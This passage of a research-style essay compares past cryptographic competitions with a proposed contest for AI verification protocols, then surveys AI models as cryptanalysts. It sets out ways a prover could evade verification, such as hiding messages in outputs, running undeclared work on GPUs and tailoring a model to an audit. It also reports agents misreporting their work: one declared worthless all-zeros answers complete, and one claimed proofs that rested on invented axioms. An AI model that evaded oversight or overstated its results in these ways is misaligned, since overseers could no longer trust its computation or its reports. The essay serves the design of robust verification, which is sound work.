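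All the entries do the same job, so a cryptanalyst who has learned to attack one can reuse much of that work on the next. Anyone who breaks an entry before the organisers make their next cut can eliminate it, which makes a better paper than breaking a scheme nobody had considered using. Entrants have a further motive, since eliminating a rival improves their own chances. If people expect to use the winner, even a partial attack on it will find readers. In the earlier comparison between AES and a verification protocol, these effects would raise the value of full and partial breaks and reduce the work needed to get started.

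The website Cryptographic competitions (2014), which Bernstein maintains, gives participation figures. AES, announced in 1997, attracted 15 entries from 50 cryptographers. eSTREAM, a European search for stream ciphers announced in 2004, attracted 34 entries from 100 cryptographers, and SHA-3, announced in 2007, attracted 64 from 200. Each competition had about three cryptographers per entry. More people analysed the AES entries than submitted them, and eSTREAM prompted hundreds of evaluations of security and performance.

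### Whether competitions reduce the risk

*Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) examines how much these contests improve security, and finds it far from clear that an entry gets more analysis per year than a design outside a competition. A competition may draw experts away from other work, but it also produces entries that would not otherwise exist. Public analysis takes the time of the few experts who are able and willing to do it, and "this valuable time is divided across a huge number of proposals".

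The dates of past competitions show how little time reviewers may have had for each entry. The last column gives the time one reviewer would spend on a winning entry if they worked on the competition full time and divided their time equally among the entries still in it.

| Competition | Entries at the start and after each cut | Months from deadline to result | Reviewer's months on a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
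| AES | 15, 5, 1 | 28 | 3.7 |
| eSTREAM | 34, 27, 16, 8 | 36 | 1.6 |
| SHA-3 | 51, 14, 5, 1 | 48 | 5.8 |
| Password Hashing Competition | 24, 9, 1 | 16 | 1.2 |
| CAESAR | 56, 29, 15, 7, 6 | 59 | 3.6 |

NIST admitted only 51 of the 64 SHA-3 submissions to the first round. CAESAR, a competition for ciphers that also detect tampering, ran for more than twice as long as the AES competition, but each of its winners would have received no more of the reviewer's time than the AES winner. Reviewers actually concentrate on the favourites, so these figures probably understate the time winners get.

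Even a dedicated competition may attract too little scrutiny. Bernstein quotes European experts who called the effort spent on the five AES finalists "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES, the earlier standard. eSTREAM's committee selected the cipher F-FCSR, then removed it five months later because researchers had broken it. Human reviewers also missed weaknesses in Hawk and SpoC, entries in two later NIST competitions.

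Bernstein estimates the remaining risk with a simple formula. Let p(M) be the chance that someone publishes a break of a design within M months, and let p(∞) be the chance that anyone ever does. If the organisers pick a random entry that has survived 36 months, the chance that it is breakable is

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36))

In Bernstein's hypothetical example, researchers break 100 of 1,000 designs within 36 months and another 10 by month 180. The winner, chosen from the 900 designs still unbroken after 36 months, therefore has at least a 10/900 chance of being breakable, or about 1.1%. Cryptographers routinely worry about much smaller risks.

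Organisers seldom pick at random, though, and tend to prefer fast designs. A designer can often gain speed by giving up some security margin. NIST wrote that the cipher Serpent appeared to have a "high" security margin and Rijndael an "adequate" one. It chose Rijndael as AES, and its only complaints about Serpent concerned performance.

For example, suppose researchers break 30% of fast designs within 36 months and 37% eventually. A fast design that survives the 36 months then has a 10% chance of being breakable. These percentages are invented, and Bernstein accepts that real data might show that fast designs are safer. Users could also use the extra speed to run more rounds, although in practice few do.

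Bernstein's complaint about publication incentives applies to competitions too. Researchers can publish papers about breaking systems and about replacing them, so "it's safer for us if our core cryptography keeps failing". Requiring every cipher to have twice as many rounds as it seems to need would prevent most breaks, but it would also make papers harder to publish.

Entrants in an AI verification contest would be tempted in the same way, because a protocol has less overhead when it samples fewer steps or tolerates larger errors. The organisers could set an acceptable overhead, say 10%, and give no credit for going below it. Entrants would then have a reason to use all of the allowed overhead for security.

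### The Password Hashing Competition

The Password Hashing Competition shows that a small field can run a public competition without a budget. Websites store hashes of passwords, and someone who steals the hashes can guess passwords until the hash of one matches. A good password hash takes so much memory to compute that guessing in bulk becomes expensive.

Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a cryptographer, proposed the Password Hashing Competition on Twitter in late 2012. The competition lists 20 organisers, including academics, software engineers, professional password crackers and one NIST employee. In *Password Hashing Competition*, a talk at NIST, Aumasson reports that the organisers had no funding and worked in their free time. They published the call for entries in early 2013, had 24 entries by the end of March 2014, cut them to nine that December and chose Argon2 in July 2015. Aumasson credits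 the contest with "as much progress in 2 years as in the past 20 years".

But Aumasson also lists the amount of outside cryptanalysis among the things that could have been better. Designs could lose because too few people had looked at them. According to the Password Hashing Competition's *PHC status report* (2015), the panel turned down an entry called RIG partly because it had "received less attention" than a similar one, and another because nobody had explored its approach enough in the time available.

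The winner also received less review than the timetable suggests. Argon2 was an overhaul of the finalist Argon, and the panel at first rejected the change. Aumasson (2015) announced in *PHC winner and special recognitions* that the panel had selected Argon2 "as a basis" for the final version. Public discussion of the details took about three more months.

Boneh et al. later showed that an attacker could compute Argon2i, one of Argon2's two main versions, in the same time with far less memory than its designers had claimed was necessary. *Towards practical attacks on Argon2i and balloon hashing* examined whether related attacks also worked on a revised version at practical memory sizes. *On the Depth-Robustness and Cumulative Pebbling Cost of Argon2i*, by Blocki and Zhou, presented a better attack but also proved a limit on how much further such attacks could improve. By then libsodium, a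 popular open-source library, included Argon2. The winner's adoption gave researchers a reason to do the analysis that the contest's volunteers had not finished in time.

### CAESAR

CAESAR had more money and time. A NIST grant covered part of the work, and entries were due 14 months after Bernstein announced the contest in January 2013. Bernstein counts 56 entries, while TU Graz's *Ascon*, a page by the team behind one of the winners, gives 57. According to *The State of the Authenticated Encryption*, the contest led to a large amount of research on attacks, designs and proofs.

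Cryptographic competitions' *CAESAR submissions* marks nine entries as withdrawn after researchers broke them. Cryptographic competitions' *CAESAR* (2019) shows four rounds, and a workshop in each of the first three years after the deadline. The final result came in February 2019, about a year later than planned, because entrants and cryptanalysts asked for more time.

The selection committee had 17 cryptographers and Bernstein, its non-voting secretary. Members based their choices on published analyses but did not have to publish their own reasoning. Bernstein wanted them to use their judgement about which designs looked dangerous, and thought top experts would refuse to serve if they had to defend every guess in public. Three of the six winning ciphers had a committee member among their designers. That may be hard to avoid in such a small field, but rival governments would be less willing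 to accept it.

By January 2024, almost five years after the CAESAR result, nobody had published a break of any of the six winning ciphers. In 2023 the US standards body NIST chose one of them, Ascon, as the winner of its own 56-entry competition for ciphers suited to small devices.

### What an AI verification contest could copy

AI verification resembles password hashing in 2012. People are dissatisfied with the existing tools, many ideas are untested, and judging them well requires several kinds of expertise. A panel would need not only cryptographers but also people who understand GPUs and machine learning, much as Aumasson's panel needed password crackers.

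However, the entries would be much harder to specify. Every AES entry turned a 128-bit block and a key into another 128-bit block, whereas a verification protocol may involve messages, recorded data, devices on cables and secure facilities. CAESAR's planners considered asking for complete secure sessions, which are closer to what users need than a cipher is, but people worried that sessions would require too much new analysis at once. Bernstein also recommends limiting the complexity of the security goals so that analysts can concentrate on fewer questions.

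For AI, that suggests starting with inference, the use of a finished model. Training matters more for many proposed treaties, but inference is easier to test. Verifying inference could also have commercial uses, since customers may want proof that a company ran the model they paid for.

### The claim, the hardware and the adversary

The contest could ask for a protocol that proves that the prover ran a committed model on the recorded inputs, with the declared hardware and software, and obtained exactly the recorded outputs.

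*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that such an exact claim is realistic. Cankaya ran language models repeatedly on rented Nvidia GPUs with two common software packages. Results matched to the last bit as long as the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together) stayed the same. The exceptions were some models in compressed integer formats, where parallel threads add to one total in whatever order they finish. The organisers could exclude those models.

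Exact matching also rules out several ways to cheat. If the verifier has to tolerate small differences, a prover can hide messages in them or secretly process extra requests in the same batch. To prevent this, the prover has to record one number for each pass through the model, the batch size.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the arithmetic of Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. It reproduces every rounding step, using stored tables for operations that the chips approximate. One 4-gigabyte table covers every possible input to a single instruction. Most tests covered individual parts of Qwen 3 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, but Cankaya also checked one pass through all 36 layers.

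The contest could use this program as the reference for the two Nvidia GPUs it covers, the A100 and H100, so that people without access to the chips could take part. The organisers should pay someone else to write a second version, because an error in the only reference would let a wrong answer pass as correct.

Liu and Sharma define the attacker's powers for their training protocol in a way that the contest could adapt. Their trainer controls the scripts, data, memory and storage, and can collude with the program that produces the evidence. In the contest, the prover could likewise:

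- change any software on its own machines;
- choose the model and inputs with full knowledge of the protocol;
- run undeclared work on the same GPUs;
- hide messages in the outputs.

The prover would not be allowed to open the verifier's devices or learn its random challenges early. Testbeds such as Lucid's would cover physical tampering instead. Attacks on SHA-256 would also not count, because others already look for them.

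An entry would count as broken if someone got the verifier to accept a wrong output, or ran undeclared work that used more than 1% of a GPU's capacity. A panel would also judge attacks in which the claim is true but useless, such as tailoring a model to an audit, which Luck and colleagues described.

### Rounds and scaled-down challenges

| Stage | Months | Entries | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
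| Call for entries | 12 | None yet | Draft rules and reference programs |
| First round | 12 | 8 | One layer of a small model, with few random checks |
| Second round | 18 | 3 | A complete 4-billion-parameter model |
| Final review | 6 | 1 | The full protocol on current GPUs |

Although small models make experiments cheaper, they do not necessarily weaken a protocol, whereas reducing the number of checks weakens any protocol that checks random samples. If 1% of the records are false, 100 random checks miss all of them 37% of the time. An attacker who escapes detection noticeably more often than that is doing better than chance, even if the attack would still fail against the usual 1,000 checks. Analysts could publish and compare such results, as they do with attacks on versions of AES with fewer rounds.

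Anyone who breaks an entry should get credit as soon as they publish the attack, and the entrants should have to respond publicly. CAESAR had a similar rule, and anyone who lobbied the committee privately risked disqualification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could guide evaders, but immediate publication does little harm during the contest because nobody relies on the entries. If an attack also works on equipment already in use, the manufacturer could get 90 days to repair the equipment before the attack is published.

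Designers should be able to repair their entries between rounds, but not replace them. In the Password Hashing Competition, the winning design, Argon2, replaced its designers' original entry, Argon, after Argon had become a finalist, so Argon2 missed the earlier round of review. Once the finalists are chosen, the panel should accept only small repairs, and should extend the final review if an entry needs a larger change.

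### How many entries reviewers can handle

The discovery-rate model gives a rough limit on the number of entries. Let r be the number of outside reviewers working full time. Let v be the attack work that each competing team contributes, also in full-time experts. If everyone divides their attention evenly among n entries, each entry gets about r/n + v experts. At a discovery rate of a per expert-year, the expected wait for a given flaw in any entry, including the eventual winner, is

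1 / (a(r/n + v))

The next table assumes four outside reviewers, teams that each contribute a quarter of an expert, and a rate of 0.1.

| Entries | Experts per entry | Expected wait for a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 8 years |
| 8 | 0.75 | 13 years |
| 16 | 0.5 | 20 years |
| 32 | 0.375 | 27 years |

A lone design that gets half an expert's attention also has an expected wait of 20 years. With more than 16 entries, the contest therefore slows the search for a flaw in the winner until the organisers eliminate some entries. If each team contributed at least half an expert's attention, the wait would never be longer than for the lone design, however many entries there were, so Bernstein's concern applies when additional entries bring too few reviewers with them.

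Eliminating entries between rounds matters more than the contest's total length. In the proposed contest, the winning entry gets 0.75 expert-years of scrutiny in the first round. If the organisers keep paying the losing teams to attack the finalists, it gets another 3 in the second round and about 3 in the final review. Assuming a 50% chance of a flaw at the start, and that all flaws are equally hard to find, the chance of an undiscovered flaw falls to 34% over the three years. Without a contest, half of one expert's time over the same period would reduce it only to 46%.

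If the same six experts had spent those three years on a single design, the chance would have fallen to 14%. So if a sponsor already knows which design it wants and can hire the reviewers, it should have them study that design instead of holding a contest. A contest makes more sense when nobody knows which approach is best, or when people will join only if they can enter their own designs. After the contest, the reviewers would still have to study the winner for almost four more years to bring the chance down to 5%.

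### Length and cost

The proposed contest would take four years from the call to the result, so a call in early 2027 would produce a winner in early 2031. AES took 45 months, the Password Hashing Competition about two and a half years, and CAESAR just over six years. The result would come later than 2031 if the schedule slips as CAESAR's did.

The budget below again assumes $300,000 per expert-year. The numbers of staff and the amounts for equipment and prizes are guesses.

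| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Grants for eight teams to design their entries | $2.4 million |
| The teams' work attacking one another's entries | $1.8 million |
| Four outside reviewers for three years | $3.6 million |
| Three organisers and engineers for four years | $3.6 million |
| GPUs and workshops | $1.4 million |
| Prizes for attacks | $1 million |
| Total | $13.8 million |

*The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) gives the best figure for comparison. Its most cautious estimate puts the net benefit of NIST's AES programme at $844.5 million in 1996 value, with benefits 29 times the costs, which implies a cost of about $30 million. The contest itself must have cost NIST less, because the programme also included two decades of testing products that use AES. But the $30 million excludes the work of entrants and cryptanalysts whom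 NIST did not pay.

The Password Hashing Competition needed no budget because its volunteers had jobs elsewhere and cared about passwords. An AI verification contest could also save money by relying on volunteers, but it would then probably get too little outside analysis as well.

### Too few teams and unlike entries

Eight entries may be optimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes cryptographic protocols for proving training as nascent, and proofs of inference are only somewhat further along. At three people per entry, as in the older competitions, the 24 people who wrote the four attack papers could form eight teams, leaving none as outside reviewers. Grants could bring in blockchain engineers and GPU programmers, but the organisers should be ready to run the contest with four entries, which would also leave more reviewers for each.

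The entries may be hard to rank because they rest on different assumptions. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol in which two servers run the same computation, and they assume at least one server is honest. If the servers disagree, the verifier can find out which is right in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. This could work well for a customer using two competing companies, but not for checking a state that owns both servers. Cankaya and colleagues describe a system that records what enters and leaves a data centre but relies on another method to check whether the computation was correct. Their system could form part of an entry but could not compete with a complete one.

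CAESAR dealt with such differences by choosing winners for three separate uses. This would be risky in a smaller field because it would divide the reviewers among the categories. A better rule would be to fix the trust assumptions in the call for submissions and exclude any entry that needs different ones, even if the entry is good. The password panel rejected PolyPassHash because it did a different job from the one the panel had asked for.

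Even speed is hard to compare fairly. During the AES competition, one researcher reported that Rijndael took 1,276 processor cycles per block on a Pentium, while a team reported 320 on the same kind of chip. The team had probably written a better program. Bernstein recommends counting only the fastest available program for each design, since that is what users would choose. Later competitions used a public toolkit that anyone could run, and an AI verification contest would need one from the start.

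### Hardware that changes during the contest

GPU arithmetic is less stable than the 128-bit block size that AES entrants could rely on throughout their contest. In Cankaya's tests, major updates to Nvidia's software libraries changed a model's intermediate values by 1% to 5%, and different generations of chips add numbers in different groupings. Several such changes could occur during a four-year contest.

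The organisers could freeze one set of chips and software versions for attacks so that results stay comparable. Each year they could ask the remaining entrants to adapt their protocols to a newer chip and report how much work it took. An entry that needed a year of specialist work for every new GPU would be a poor choice for a treaty, even if it was secure on the A100.

The password panel faced a small version of this problem. It turned down an entry called AntCrypt partly because floating-point arithmetic makes results harder to reproduce on different machines. Entrants in an AI contest would find floating-point arithmetic harder to avoid because most models use it.

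### Organisers that rival states could trust

The history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows how a state can use influence over a competition. Bernstein quotes an internal US National Security Agency history, large parts of which became public in 2008 and 2013. Officials had asked whether the standard could be strong enough to stop most attackers, yet "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature". The agency worked on the cipher with IBM before IBM submitted the final design, and argued for a 48-bit key. The agency and IBM compromised on 56 bits. In a public speech in 1979, the agency's director denied that it had tampered with the standard to weaken it, calling the allegation "totally false".

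Banning intelligence agencies from the contest would not solve this, because they can secretly hire consultants. CAESAR required all entrants to explain their design choices, analyse how someone could hide a weakness in the cipher, and state that they had not hidden one. A dishonest entrant could lie, but would still have to explain the design to experts, who might find the explanation unconvincing.

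For a treaty, each rival state could nominate the same number of panel members, and the panel could require broad agreement to select a winner. Either side could then block a design it distrusted, but it could also block a secure design that would catch its own cheating. The panel should therefore have to publish its reasons, unlike CAESAR's committee. The neutral members would need enough expertise to tell whether an objection was technical or political.

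### Who would use the winner

NIST could promise entrants in its AES competition that the US government would adopt the winning cipher. No state can yet promise that a treaty will use an AI verification protocol, so teams would have less reason to enter a competition for one.

The organisers of a verification competition could not promise that anyone would adopt the winning protocol. The organisers of the Password Hashing Competition couldn't either, but programmers could add its winner, Argon2, to their software without permission. A protocol for inference could spread similarly if cloud companies offered it to customers. Governments could help by promising, before the contest starts, to run the winner on one of their own clusters for several years. That would be a much smaller commitment than a treaty, and it would give entrants a user and cryptanalysts a working system to attack.

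## AI systems as cryptanalysts

Contracts, prizes and competitions all draw on the same few specialists. AI models can do additional work without those specialists, and in 2026 the models began to find flaws that experts had missed.

### The attacks on Hawk and AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the two best-documented results, both from the model Claude Mythos Preview. The first was an attack on Hawk, a signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to The Hacker News, Hawk was one of nine candidates left in NIST's search for additional signature schemes, and the only one based on lattices.

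Recovering a Hawk key means finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a suitable symmetry of the lattice would make this much easier, because the attacker would then only need to find a short vector in a lattice with about half as many dimensions. The model was the first to find such a symmetry.

Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. Their human supervisor was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, a third of the price assumed earlier for an expert-year.

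Anthropic's attack on Hawk reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version, which Hawk's designers had published as a target for attacks, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic's program needs less than four hours on a 96-core server. Attacking the versions meant for real use would still take far too much computation to be practical. For the smaller of them, the estimate fell from 2^150 to 2^108 basic operations. Hawk's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme a day after Anthropic published the attack, because doubling the parameters would have made Hawk uncompetitive.

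The Hawk attack was easy to check. The program recovers a working key and signs a message with it, and NIST's reference software accepts the signature.

The AES result was much harder to check. The best earlier attack of its kind on seven-round AES tries 256 values one after another and looks each one up in an enormous table. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other savings the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one. It is still far too slow to run, so Anthropic's code recovers a complete key only from a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For AES itself, the code measures individual steps, and Anthropic projects the total from them.

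The model developed the attack in about a week. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, so specialists would probably have been quicker.

### What CryptanalysisBench measured

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tested five models on 191 schemes, most of them losing entries from four NIST competitions. Tier 1 has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 has 142 schemes, all but a few with no published practical attack. The models tried to break these at full strength and in versions weakened to three levels of difficulty. A separate challenge set contains versions of widely studied ciphers, such as seven-round AES, that nobody can yet break in practice.

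Each model reads a scheme's source code and writes a program to attack it. A separate machine holds the secret keys and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The scheme counts as broken if the program also succeeds against fresh keys, so nobody has to judge whether the attack is real. The table gives the percentage of schemes each model broke in at least one of two attempts of two hours each.

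| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, easy | Tier 2, medium | Tier 2, hard | Tier 2, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7 | 35.7 | 23.6 | 16.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5 | 19.3 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5 | 17.1 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5 | 22.1 | 13.6 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3 | 14.3 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |

Models have improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 schemes in Tier 1, and its successor, Sonnet 5, broke 37.

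The last column overstates what the models found. Together they broke 14 schemes in Tier 2 at full strength, but ten of the attacks exploited errors in the designers' programs and two exploited gaps in the written specifications. The other two attacks, on SpoC and KINDI, exploited flaws in the designs themselves, and both flaws seem to have been unknown before.

SpoC is a cipher that also detects tampering. Its 128-bit version skips the first scrambling step when there is nothing to encrypt or authenticate. An attacker who obtains one encryption of an empty message and another of a single block can work out the cipher's whole internal state, run the scrambling backwards and recover the key. Earlier public attacks either worked only on weakened versions or needed a great deal of data against a smaller variant.

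KINDI is a scheme for exchanging secret keys. Most such schemes re-encrypt the message after decrypting it and compare the result with the ciphertext that arrived, which stops an attacker from learning anything by sending altered ciphertexts. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, and published a proof that it was unnecessary because only one ciphertext could produce a given key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can produce the same key, and used this to recover the secret.

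The benchmark also measures effort, which the record of human cryptanalysis does not. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, its failures in Tier 1 fell from seven schemes to two. If all the schemes were equally hard to break, eight times as much work should have left almost none. The earlier model of varying difficulty, with g = 1, predicts that one would remain. The sample is small, but like the software data, it suggests that discovery rates fall as the search goes on. However, these results measure the time needed to produce a working attack, not just to find a weakness, and in Tier 2 the two-hour run had already located the weakness in most of the cases where only the sixteen-hour run succeeded.

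### Why neglected designs may gain most

SpoC and KINDI had flaws simple enough that they may have survived mainly because few people looked closely. Liu, Jia and colleagues call this "security by scarcity of human attention" in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026). They say the best analysts have concentrated on a few standards such as AES and SHA-3, leaving many lightweight ciphers, hashes designed for zero-knowledge proofs, and specialised protocols with too little analysis.

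An AI agent can work on a protocol that offers no prestige, and it can read a new design in minutes. Suppose a sponsor runs agents that do the work of two full-time experts. At the discovery rate of 0.1 used earlier, adding these agents to a protocol that ten experts already study shortens the expected wait for a given flaw from a year to ten months. For a protocol that gets the equivalent of half a full-time expert, the wait falls from 20 years to four.

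AI cryptanalysis can cost very little. Agents run by Liu and colleagues produced 13 practical results on Keccak and on hash functions built from AES. One was a collision in a small, six-round version of Keccak, which solved a public challenge that had stood for 15 years. The researchers spent less than $1,000 on the models, excluding the cost of the computers that ran the attacks. At such prices, a sponsor could repeat the search for every draft of a protocol.

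But agents also have less prior research to build on when a protocol is new. The Hawk attack built on van Gent and Pulles's theorem, and the models in the benchmark mostly applied known methods. A paper published in May 2026, after the models' training data ended, revealed a weakness in AIMer, one of the benchmark's schemes. No model rediscovered the paper's main method. A few recovered the secret with simpler algebra, but only when they had more data than the paper's method needs.

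This matters less for AI verification protocols if their flaws resemble those found so far, which required no advance in cryptanalysis.

### Which flaws suit this method

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on agents that wrote security software and proved it correct. Its main lesson is that "an agent can only achieve what it receives feedback on". An agent looking for flaws in a verification protocol would get exact feedback on some and none on others.

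| Flaw | What the agent submits | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| A missing constraint in a circuit | A proof of a wrong result | The verifier accepts the proof, and a reference program gives a different result |
| A weakness in the random checks | A prover that falsifies 1% of its records | The prover escapes 100 checks in at least 15 of 20 trials |
| A cheap way to invent a training history | A log for a model that the agent did not train | The verifier accepts the log, and making it took less computation than training |
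| A specification gap | An argument that a valid proof omits something users need | Nothing |

Running the verifier's own software automatically shows whether a forged proof is accepted. AI agents could therefore attack the floating-point circuits in the June 2026 design for verifying training before anyone offers people a bounty to do the same.

Attacks on random checks must be tested over repeated trials, because a cheating prover sometimes escapes detection by luck. At these settings, a prover with no real attack escapes 37% of the time, so it would escape at least 15 times in 20 trials in only about one of every 2,000 such sets of trials.

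Specification gaps are harder for AI systems to find because no test shows what an auditor needs to know. Luck and colleagues had to ask that question to come up with the idea of tailoring a model to an audit. Once they had the idea, a program could measure how badly such a model did on fresh data.

Ordinary software has a similar problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that violate a program's unwritten rules but rarely cause a failure that automated tools detect. The team tried four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

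Agents can still suggest gaps for people to judge. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026), agents produce candidate flaws with exact evidence, and a researcher decides whether each one is a break, a defect or a gap in what the scheme covers. Eight published constructions failed to meet their claims. One was a commitment scheme that let the same commitment be opened to any message, which would be fatal in a verification protocol. Each failure was one level above the mathematical assumption supporting the scheme, much as the known flaws in AI verification protocols are above the primitives. Three other schemes survived but guaranteed less than a reader might assume.

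Mai, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* that an agent checking a written security proof has no signal like a program crash to confirm that an error it finds is real. The system they describe instead scores agents against flaws that experts have already identified and a grading guide that experts revise when it fails to settle a case.

### Flaws that AI found in proof systems

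Companies that audit blockchain software have already used AI to look for flaws in zkVMs, the kind of virtual machine that the June 2026 design would rely on. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes one firm's search of a zkVM called OpenVM. General-purpose models with simple prompts labelled several findings critical or high, but none was exploitable. Adding written guidance from the firm's experts did not help. The firm's specialised tool then found a critical flaw in one of OpenVM's libraries, in a search that lasted more than nine hours.

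The library checks equations that several kinds of proofs and signatures depend on. To save work, it accepts a number from the prover, but it did not fully check that the number was the right kind. A dishonest prover could therefore make any false equation pass. OpenVM has fixed the library, and the flaw did not affect the underlying proof system.

An audit of another zkVM, Miden, found a similar mistake. Auditors at the security firm Trail of Bits had six months to prepare and used AI agents to build tools that Miden lacked, including a program that translates its low-level code into a more readable form (Dahlgren, 2026, *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*). These tools revealed an unchecked value from the prover that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds. The agents' work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library.

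In both flaws, the software failed to check values that the prover supplied. The June 2026 design adds eight circuits to RISC Zero, and each handles prover-supplied values, so the same tools might work well on these circuits.

Automated tools other than language models can also search for flaws cheaply. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports that automated testing found 14 previously unknown flaws in zkVMs, and that the maintainers confirmed and fixed all of them. But most existing tools would be of little use here. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs, finds that they focus almost entirely on circuits written in one language, Circom, and support zkVMs poorly.

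A zkVM can also prove the wrong thing if the compiler mistranslates the program. The proof is then valid but describes a different computation. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) studies this danger, which would also apply to the public checker in the June 2026 design. The researchers used AI agents, on a subscription that costs about €180 a month, to turn known compiler bugs into test programs. One researcher checked every agent result that the paper relies on.

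### The time needed to check and repair

As searching takes less effort, checking makes up more of the total work. Chaliasos and Pham did not have time to examine in depth each of the many findings their tool returned on OpenVM. Suppose one candidate in 50 is real and an expert needs a day to reject a false one. Each real flaw then takes about 50 days of expert time to find, even if the search itself takes no effort.

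Green, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer, considers human checking of models' results the main bottleneck. In Green's experience, models are good at producing real results but even better at producing ones that only look real, so they can increase the need for human attention. Anthropic similarly predicts that academic cryptographers will struggle to keep up with checking models' output.

Machine-checked proofs help, but someone still has to examine what they prove. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an agent that reported proving 97.1% of the required conditions. A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, and all but one of those axioms were invalid. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a program that derived keys incorrectly still passed every formal check.

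A sponsor with few experts should therefore start with attacks that a program can confirm, and save the experts' time for gaps in the specification. It could also require agents to produce a working attack on a weakened version of the protocol before anyone reads their argument about the full version. Liu and colleagues organise their searches this way.

Someone also has to fix the flaws. OpenVM and Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library CIRCL both have maintainers. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that the same firm's tools found seven bugs in CIRCL, all since fixed. A protocol that exists only as a paper may have nobody whose job is to respond. If two states already rely on it, both have to agree on the repair, and reviewers have to examine the new version.

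### Reviewers who share a model

Ten reports that find no flaw are less reassuring if the reviewers all used the same model. *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* describes an example from July 2026, when two teams posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography about three hours apart. The teams had worked in very different ways and without knowing of each other, but both credited the core ideas to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

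Ivezic, who wrote the article, accepts that this shows two teams converging on a correct answer, not on the same mistake. Human reviewers also share teachers and textbooks. The concern is that copies of one model have the same training, so they may all overlook the same flaw, and their users would have no way to notice.

CryptanalysisBench shows that different models' failures overlap. All five models failed on the same three Tier 1 schemes. If their failures had been independent, there would have been only about a 4% chance of all five failing on even one scheme in that tier. This does not establish that the models share a blind spot, because some schemes are harder to attack than others. Mythos 5 broke at least two of the three when it had sixteen hours.

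What a verifier could learn from repeated searches would be limited if they all missed the same flaws. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a protocol has a flaw, and that a model can never find 30% of such flaws. Even if the model searches many times and finds nothing, the chance that a flaw remains cannot fall below 23%. Adding a second model that also misses 30% of flaws would lower this limit to 8% if its misses were independent of the first model's, but would not lower it at all if it missed the same flaws.

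Reviewers should therefore report which models they used and which parts they checked themselves. A sponsor could require models from different developers and at least one human reviewer who forms a view before seeing the models' reports. The proof checker Lean is more independent than any of these reviewers because it has no training in common with them, but it can check only what someone has stated formally.

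### Searches that stop too soon

Models sometimes give up because they have learned that a problem is hard. When Anthropic's researcher first asked for a better attack on AES, the model replied that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher had to send several messages telling it to keep looking for new ideas. The researcher could persist because the goal was a publishable result, but someone running a routine check on a protocol might have accepted the first answer.

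Liu and colleagues use the term "authority hallucination" for cases where a model reads that one approach has failed and concludes that no approach can work. To prevent this, they have one agent argue that an attack is still possible, while others check the results without seeing the reasoning behind them.

Published work can also mislead a model. When Fluri and colleagues supplied the standard paper on attacking a scheme called pqsigrm, the model followed the paper's method, which takes a lot of computation, and missed a forgery that takes far less and that it had found without the paper. Few papers have been written about verification protocols, but a security proof by a protocol's designers could mislead a model in the same way, even if the proof contains an error like KINDI's.

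Some models fail in the opposite way. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that broke none of the Tier 1 schemes, often submitted a worthless answer, such as a key of all zeros, and declared the task complete.

An AI search that finds no flaws is weak evidence that a protocol is secure unless the sponsor knows how well the model searches. The sponsor can measure this by planting known flaws in copies of the protocol. Testing human reviewers this way takes up their scarce time and works only until they learn what to expect. A model can start afresh on each copy, so the sponsor can repeat the test hundreds of times.

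### Who has the strongest models

Cheaters can use AI too. If AI makes both sides ten times as productive, the public's chance of finding a given flaw first does not change. If it makes only the cheater's experts ten times as productive, the chance that ten public experts find the flaw before five of the cheater's falls from 67% to 17%. Equal access would still help the verifier, because more flaws would become public before anyone relied on the protocol.

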